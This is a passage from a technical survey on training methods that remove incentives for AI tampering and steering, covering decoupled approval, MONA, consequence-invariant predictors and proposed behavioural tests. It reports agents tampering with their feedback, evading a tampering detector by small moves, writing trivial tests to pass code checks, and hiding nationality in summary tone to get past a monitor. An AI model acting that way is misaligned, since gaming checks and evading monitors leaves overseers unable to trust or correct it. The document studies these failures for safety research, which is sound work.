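Suppose that tampering adds 10 points only when the supervisor is judging tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average score is $10p$ for tampering and 1 for working. The update favours working when $p$ is below 0.1. Above 0.1, it favours tampering, which raises $p$ further. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the guarantee might survive weaker assumptions if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough during training.

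The supervisor's judgements also have to be accurate, and decoupling makes this harder. When the agent takes a different action from the one being judged, the supervisor never sees what the judged action would have led to.

A further condition concerns what else uses the scores. The parameters determine the action taken as well as the query, so a causal path still runs from the parameters through tampering to the observed score. The full gradient of that score would contain a second term,

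$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)],$$

which rewards tampering. Decoupled approval leaves this term out, much as training on sampled text often leaves out the sampling term. Selecting agents by their recorded scores would bring the reward for tampering back, because in the example an agent that always tampers averages 10 and one that always works averages 1.

Independent sampling is not enough for every learning algorithm, as Uesato and colleagues found when they also adapted Q-learning. The policy changes during training, and in periods when it assigns tampering a high probability, the agent both takes and queries that action more often. Queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores, even though they don't cause the inflation. Giving larger updates to less likely queries corrects for this.

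The test used the two-action problem, with 100 runs per method. With the correction, the agent preferred working at more than 80% of the steps in 98% of runs. Without it, the agent did so in only 15% of runs, and with ordinary approval Q-learning it never did. The failure resembles the earlier case in which Q-learning learned to cooperate with its own past actions.

### The REALab experiments of 2020

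Uesato and colleagues tested their method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback. An agent that pushes or carries a block therefore changes its own feedback. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to collect the small ones first.

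The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the displayed score ever differed from the true score by more than 10. They measured performance by the true reward:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
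| Decoupled approval Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent never received feedback from the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. Its 6% rate roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate.

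Much of the improvement came from learning short-sightedly from approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained that way did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. The policy-gradient agents' returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to distinguish, since returns varied by up to 1 point between the two training runs for each method.

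The detector caught every held-out episode of tampering by an ordinary agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval needed no detector, and the supervisor in this experiment did not try to discourage tampering.

In a second task, where the supervisor did disapprove of tampering, every approval-trained agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. In a test on 1,000 small random problems, the decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own return on every problem, while the ordinary policy gradient did so on 35%.

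These experiments tested the incentive under favourable conditions. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards, so its approval was far more reliable than a person's might be. Training took roughly 100 million steps, which would be impractical with human judgements.

### MONA

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) keeps short-sighted learning from approval but judges the action that the agent takes. It targets plans in which one action prepares the ground for a later gain. At each step, the agent maximizes

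$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must form this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Because the agent has no control incentive on anything after the current step, it gains nothing by preparing a trick that the overseer would not recognize as useful.

This is close to setting the discount factor to zero in on-policy distillation, but MONA also uses the overseer's judgement to replace the foresight the agent has lost.

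Its main experiments used a grid environment and two tasks for the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first language task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to make the tests trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

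In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used its own summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

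The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, which was more negative for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality hardly ever detected this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and its performance stayed the same when nationality was changed.

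The loan experiment provides weaker evidence about whether monitoring causes concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

In the grid, called Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these rates from the data released with the original experiments:

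| Training method | Blocks the camera for extra reward | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A short-sighted learner might avoid the trick only because it never discovers it. The MONA paper tested this by starting training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick under MONA, which supports the explanation based on incentives.

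### How much the approval may depend on results

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer looks at results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers computed the approval for a summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and recording whether the copy made the rewarded decision. The model in training again learned to encode nationality in its tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. Computing approval this way had restored a causal path from the summary to the reward through the frozen copy's decision.

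*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer watches the whole episode in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

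Real overseers will be less accurate than the ideal one in the table. Heath tested approval from small classifiers trained to predict intended and unintended behaviour. His best reported run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to exploit the camera. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

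MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the action being judged. Decoupled approval addresses the tricks in which an action corrupts its own score, so the two methods could complement each other. It would not help if the overseer wrongly approves of the action.

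Selecting models by measured reward would undo the protection, as it would with decoupled approval. In the programming task, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward by exploiting the tests, so this selection would favor it.

### Comparison with teacher forcing

All four methods limit what training can reward, but they do so at different links and make different demands on the designer:

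| Method | Link removed | Influence that training still rewards | What the designer must guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing on a finished text | From prediction to data | None on the text | Predictions affect neither the content nor the choice of training texts |
| Current-reward-function optimization, TI-ignoring | From later reward functions to reward | Any change to the world that today's reward function values | The reward function acts on the world only through the agent and receives accurate information |
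| Decoupled approval | From the action taken to the feedback, as far as the update is concerned | Actions that the supervisor approves of | Corruption is the same for every query, and approval is accurate |
| MONA | From an action to rewards at later steps | Effects within one step, including effects on the overseer | Approval does not use observed results, and no single step can do unacceptable harm |

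Teacher forcing also interferes least with the task. A predictor does not need to alter the text, because its task is to predict the text as written. An agent, however, may lose useful abilities along with the unwanted incentive. A TI-ignoring agent cannot prepare for a correction it has good reason to expect. MONA can do at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how the expert would fare after each action, and ideal approval would make it optimal. But it discourages good plans that the overseer fails to understand. The MONA paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took the move for a blunder, so an overseer who shared their view would have trained the program not to play it.

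## Whether the trained model inherits the absence of an incentive

The proof about teacher forcing concerns how parameters are chosen during training. Once people read a deployed model's outputs and act on them, those outputs can influence later observations, so the causal diagram for deployment includes the arrow that the training diagram lacks. How the model behaves in deployment depends on how it generalizes.

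### Acting as if the answer had no effect

Everitt and colleagues assume that a deployed supervised system keeps acting as if its answer had no effect. They defend this assumption with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. On this view, we may treat a system as an agent with a goal whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to the goal.

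The assumption is plausible for narrow systems. A network that reads handwritten postcodes will read them the same way even if its readings start to influence where people send their letters. The assumption is less certain for a large language model, which could learn to represent its own influence because its training text describes how forecasts move markets and elections.

We can't use the intentional stance to work out what such a model would do with that knowledge, because two descriptions of a teacher-forced predictor fit its behaviour in training perfectly. We could describe it as an agent that maximizes its score but assumes its answers have no effect, in which case it keeps giving honest forecasts, or as one that maximizes its score by any means it has, in which case it steers outcomes as soon as it can. Everitt and colleagues say that an influence diagram models an agent that "knows"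 the framework it is facing, but a deployed predictor faces a different framework from the one it was trained in.

### Predictors that agree on every training text

A training set underspecifies a model when several rules fit the data equally well but differ on other inputs. Rubi and Johannes raise this problem for oracles that learn from historical data, which contain no case where the oracle's answer changed the outcome.

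Let $c$ be the context, $q$ the forecast and $p(x \mid c, q)$ the probability of outcome $x$ once people have read $q$. A predictor could follow any of these rules:

- **Ignore its own effect.** Report the probabilities that would hold if nobody read the forecast.
- **Match the outcome it produces.** Report a $q$ that equals $p(\cdot \mid c, q)$.
- **Seek a low loss.** Report the $q$ that minimizes $-\sum_x p(x \mid c, q)\log q(x)$.

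On a finished text, $p(x \mid c, q)$ is the same for every $q$, so all three rules give the true distribution $p(x \mid c)$. No amount of such text can separate them. They come apart in the earlier concert example, where a published forecast $q$ makes the probability of a sell-out $0.2 + 0.6q$ and the probability without a forecast is 0.4:

| Rule | Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected log loss |
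|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore its own effect | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.689 |
| Match the outcome it produces | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Seek a low loss | 0.835 or 0.165 | 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.665 |

A predictor that gives only self-confirming forecasts may still have to choose between them. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, forecasts of 80% and 30% for outcome A would each be accurate if published. The expected log loss is 0.50 for the 80% forecast and 0.61 for the 30% one, so a predictor that chooses forecasts to lower its loss gives 80%. A predictor that simply reports its estimates has no incentive to choose one over the other, so some other property of the predictor determines which it gives.

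Timing can distinguish predictors with different aims in the same way. Suppose a system can influence an event after forecasting it, which is never possible with finished texts. The system will use that influence to make its forecast come true if it aims for accuracy in hindsight, but not if it only aimed to give the best forecast at the time.

Predictors may also differ in how they add up their results over many questions. Rubi and Johannes point out that a predictor that maximizes total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes total error does best if people stop asking it questions.

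They give one reason to expect honest reporting. Every rule requires the model to estimate the probabilities, but a model that seeks a low loss must also work out which report would score best. During training, the best-scoring report is always the estimate itself, so the extra calculation is wasted, and training may favour the simpler rule of reporting the estimate.

This argument has some force, but it depends on how much extra computation steering would require. A large network may already have the machinery for choosing actions to reach a goal, because it needs it to predict people's plans. Using that machinery to steer would then take little more computation. However, the network would also have to treat its own loss as something to reduce, which predicting text doesn't require.

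Training corrects a model that distorts its forecasts to try to make later text easier to predict. But a model that seeks a low loss and recognizes that the text is already finished has nothing to gain from distortion, so it forecasts honestly. Its loss is then as low as an honest model's, and training does not correct it.

Rubi and Johannes conclude that a predictor that ignores all the effects of its answers is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make it more likely. They consider it plausible that training produces predictors that treat each question in isolation. Such a predictor would not try to influence which questions come next, but it could still choose a forecast that helps cause the outcome it predicts.

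### Steering learned from people

A model can also steer its readers without seeking a low loss. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), a non-technical overview from the research organization LawZero, describes a model of human text as having no goals as a predictor. But when people sample text from it, especially with a prompt that sets up a goal, it often behaves like an agent because the people it imitates are agents.

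Suppose a model learns from transcripts of sales calls. The salespeople offer a discount in 70% of calls, because the offer raises the chance of a sale from 20% to 30%. An accurate model gives the discount a probability of 0.7, so when it writes the salesperson's lines, it offers the discount at the same rate, and its customers buy more often as a result. Teacher forcing never rewarded the model for a sale, and giving the discount a higher probability would have increased its training loss.

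Imitated steering serves the goals of the people in the training text, such as selling things, whether or not it makes customers' replies easier to predict. The claim about teacher forcing concerns a different kind of steering, in which a predictor that sought a low loss would steer towards replies that are easy to predict, even if no salesperson ever did.

Imitation can still be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to predict the next token may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Later reinforcement learning from human feedback adds to the problem because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. A chatbot that steers its users may therefore be imitating people, following an incentive from later training, or both, even if teacher forcing gave it no incentive to steer them.

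### A predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes

Bengio and colleagues give the fullest recent reply to these objections. Their predictor estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing a text. Its training data separate facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" enters the dataset only as a record that a certain source wrote it at a certain time. For each claim in the data, the possible explanations for why someone made it must include that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to learn about the world without learning to talk like the people in its data.

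The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is obtained by giving every possible world a probability before any data arrive (the prior) and then conditioning on the dataset. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every query it can receive, including queries about the effects of its own published predictions. In the concert example, the predictor would have to answer "How likely is a sell-out if the newspaper publishes $q$?" for each $q$, and the correct answer is $0.2 + 0.6q$.

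A separate program then decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that satisfies

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = q)),$$

where $Q$ is the trained predictor, $\tilde Q$ is what the system publishes, and "do" marks an intervention. For the concert, that forecast is 0.5. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation, and the program might choose 0.1 because a written rule tells it to prefer the safest. People can inspect such a rule, unlike a preference hidden in a network's parameters.

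This answers the underspecification objection in principle. A predictor that seeks a low loss on published forecasts would deviate from the posterior on some query, so it could no longer match the loss of an honest one. The paper describes this as turning a problem of generalization into a problem of optimization.

In practice, the optimization problem may be just as hard. The exact posterior is generally impossible to compute, and the paper specifies requirements for the data processing but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Recorded outcomes also can't directly provide the right answer for every forecast the newspaper might have published but didn't. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating these counterfactuals accurately as an open problem.

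### The definition and its proof

Bengio and colleagues use relabellings of the future to test training objectives, and the same relabellings define consequence-invariance for a predictor. A relabelling $\sigma$ is a one-to-one matching of possible worlds that keeps the past, including the dataset, and preserves the prior $P_0$. For example, it might swap worlds where tomorrow's fair coin lands heads with worlds where it lands tails, along with everything that follows from the result. It could not swap rain and sunshine if the past makes rain more likely.

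A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if, for every relabelling and every pair of statements it can handle,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

It must therefore give heads and tails the same probability. In the same notation, the condition on a training objective $J$ is $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$, where $\sigma Q$'s output on each query is $Q$'s output on the relabelled query.

The proof that the posterior has this property takes one line. Let $D$ be the dataset and $P(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D)$ the posterior. Then

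$$P(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \wedge \sigma x \wedge D)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D)} = \frac{P_0(\sigma(y \wedge x \wedge D))}{P_0(\sigma(x \wedge D))} = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D)}{P_0(x \wedge D)} = P(y \mid x).$$

The second equality holds because $D$ lies in the past, so relabelling doesn't change it. The third holds because relabelling preserves the prior.

Other predictors are invariant too, including one that answers 0.5 to everything, so invariance doesn't imply accuracy. A network with random initial parameters is almost certainly not invariant, because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the condition on the training process and not on every predictor along the way.

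### Steering a random walk

An example from the paper shows what invariance adds to accuracy. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 makes itself true, because the actual probability becomes equal to it. (The inequality in the paper's formula points the wrong way for this, but the accompanying text makes the intended rule clear.)

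Suppose a predictor forecasts 0.75 when the counter is below 5 and 0.25 when it is above 5. The counter drifts to 5 and stays near it. Yet every forecast is exactly right, so checking the forecasts against the results would reveal no error.

Invariance rules this predictor out. Consider the relabelling that swaps left and right by reversing all the random inputs and replacing each published forecast with one minus itself. Let $b(z) = Q(\text{right} \mid z) - 0.5$ be the predictor's bias at position $z$. Invariance under this mirror image requires

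$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

The predictor has a bias of +0.25 at both 3 and −3, because both positions are below 5. Given its bias at 3, its bias at −3 would have to be −0.25.

The mirror symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0. A predictor satisfies the equation if it forecasts 0.25 to the right of 0, 0.75 to the left and 0.5 at 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't protect against steering towards a target that it leaves in place. In a variant, the positions form a ring and a random shift after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. An invariant predictor then can't drive the counter to any particular position.

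The exception matters for teacher forcing because the claim about teacher forcing concerns steering towards predictable outcomes rather than towards a favourite position. In the random walk, a self-fulfilling forecast of 0.75 or 0.25 has an expected log loss of 0.56, against 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5. A predictor that pushes the counter towards 0 therefore lowers its loss at every position except 0 and still passes the mirror test. An objective that scores the deployed predictor on the steps that follow also passes the test, because the mirror image of a predictable walk is equally predictable.

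A separate condition, stated in words, clearly excludes that objective by forbidding any training signal that depends on the effects of deployment. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective which favours one outcome over an equally probable one breaks both the formal condition and the verbal one. They leave the exact relationship between the two conditions to future work.

The protection also depends on the prior. Swapping left and right preserves the prior only because all possible forecasts are equally likely under it in the example. If the prior had instead assigned probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that lead to 5, the posterior would agree with those forecasts and, by the proof above, would count as invariant while the counter drifted to 5.

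An outside tester can't easily certify the property either. To demonstrate a violation, the tester has to find a relabelling that moves the relevant events and preserves the prior, then compare the predictor's answer to the original query with its answer to the relabelled one. In the real world, few relabellings are as simple as a mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many relabellings the predictor's query language can express, and the paper doesn't analyse this.

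### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training produces many imperfect predictors as it approaches the posterior, and it may stop at one of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at any given step.

They first choose a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the odds of that event by too much. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, deploying it would raise the odds of harm above a set threshold, compared with withholding every answer. Such a predictor's harmful answers can pass the guardrail only if it underestimates the harm, usually on many related queries.

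The bound divides predictors into narrow bands with about the same training loss. It uses these quantities:

- $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters are random, before training.
- $C$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band.

At every training step,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Within each band, the initial share of dangerous predictors is at most $R$, and training multiplies it by at most $C$, so the share after training is at most $CR$. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it can't exceed $CR$ either. If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. If training multiplies it by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

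So the answer depends on the sizes of $R$ and $C$, which no one can compute directly. For $R$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each of the 10,000 errors independently had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

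The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. One faulty feature, such as a tendency to rate any friendly message as safe, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had that feature, $R$ would be near $10^{-2}$. In the paper's geometric terms, dangerous predictors are no longer rare if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can easily vary.

The underspecification objection concerns this kind of error. A predictor that seeks a low loss follows a single rule, and that rule produces coordinated deviations on every query where the predictor has influence. Counting those deviations as separate errors would make the rule look far rarer than it is.

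The argument about $C$ is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could only concentrate on them by accident. Consequence-invariance removes the direct signal, but a feature that helps the predictor fit its data might still happen to make it underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether gradients and other quantities available to the optimizer distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar loss, and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

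The paper reserves the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from its definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for the rest. Its main steps have the following status:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$ | Proved, if a finite $C$ exists |
| Rewarding preferred outcomes breaks the formal condition | Argued |
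| $R$ is small for serious harms | Argued, with a proof for an idealized geometry |
| $C$ is small | Argued from the absence of a direct signal |
| Training approaches the posterior on the queries people ask | Assumed |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

A simpler result in the paper's appendix does not use $C$ or $R$. If training reaches the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the deployed system is safe in the limit, though every real system stops before that limit.

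None of this transfers directly to an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pretrained language model, though they suggest that experiments starting from one could be informative. A language model is trained to match the distribution of human text, which includes people's strategies and deceptions. A model that matched it perfectly would still imitate human steering.

### Behavioural tests of language models

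Experiments could show how a trained model treats its own influence, but they have to separate steering aimed at lowering the model's own loss from steering it has copied. In 2023, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposed testing language models with the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues had learners play against their own past actions, but it reports no results.

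The main difficulty is that the test evaluates learning algorithms, but a pretrained language model has already finished learning and receives no reward. A prompt could describe the game and the goal, but the outcome might depend heavily on the wording. The proposal's preferred method is to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that counts only the current reward. If the model still learned to cooperate, this would be, under the proposal, fairly strong evidence of a malign system and a reason not to deploy it.

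That conclusion seems too strong without a control. In the original experiments, one short-sighted algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to cooperate even though no language model was involved. Researchers would need to run the same fine-tuning on a network without pretraining to tell whether the cooperation came from the pretrained model or the algorithm.

Imitation is another confound, since a model may cooperate because many human discussions of the prisoner's dilemma recommend it. A commenter on the proposal calls this a central obstacle, because nobody can yet tell a model's own behaviour from its simulation of a far-sighted person. Someone suggested in reply that the model be tested far from its training data, for example in an invented language. The model might also recognize the test, since its training data probably include the paper that describes it.

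In a 2022 steering test, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models more than 1,000 prompts, each asking for one of two answers with equal probability. The answers began with the neutral letters A and B, but one continued with insults or falsehoods and the other was harmless. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, clearly favoured the letter of the harmless answer. They showed no such preference on control prompts, where both answers were harmless or both were offensive.

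Both answers were already in the prompt, so the models could have avoided a letter merely because it stood next to offensive words. The researchers noticed this simpler explanation after the result had first looked like evidence that the models chose a letter by anticipating the words after it. They planned to compare prompts that require only the letter with prompts that require the whole answer. A stronger preference when the whole answer is required would suggest that the models were looking ahead.

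Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about teacher forcing, because the preference appeared in fine-tuned models and was for inoffensive text rather than predictable text. The same researchers suggested a test that addresses the claim more directly. Suppose that "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data and is followed once by a strange symbol and then a long run of the letter "a". The symbol makes the rest of the text very easy to predict. A model that only predicts gives the symbol a probability of about 0.0001 after "this", while a model that steers towards easy text gives it more. The test compares the model with the frequencies in its own training data, so imitation can't explain an excess. But it requires searching an enormous corpus, and an excess could also be an ordinary error in estimating rare events.

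More recently, researchers have studied models' preferences in general. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) presented eight models with trade-offs that only an AI would face, such as those involving deletion, human oversight or the loss of computing power. Models have fewer human examples to copy when making such choices, but the confound remains because fiction and essays about AI include many machines that resist being shut down. A preference about shutdown also wouldn't show whether a model favours predictable outcomes.

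Asking the model directly is a poor substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found across nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific to the model. The most advanced models showed no detectable improvement. A model's claim that it would never skew a forecast to make it come true is therefore mainly evidence of what people expect an AI assistant to say.

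A better experiment would use cases in which imitation and loss-seeking point in different directions. The concert example can supply them. Suppose a forecast $q$ makes the probability of a sell-out $0.1 + 0.6q$ for an obscure band and $0.3 + 0.6q$ for a popular one, and squared error measures accuracy:

| Predictor | Obscure band | Popular band |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the outcome it produces | 0.25 | 0.75 |
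| Seeks a low error | 0 | 1 |
| Imitates concert promoters | High | High |

A predictor that influences concert attendance to reduce its error skews its forecast in whichever direction makes attendance more certain, even if that means an empty hall, whereas a promoter always exaggerates upward. An experimenter could also compare forecasts for publication with forecasts that nobody will read. A predictor that ignores the effect of its forecasts would give the same answer in both cases.

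The prompt would have to explain how the public responds without telling the model to minimize its error, because a model with that instruction might play the part of a forecaster who cheats. A model might also pass only because it failed to work out that cheating would lower its error, so researchers would first need to check that it can find the forecast with the lowest error when asked.
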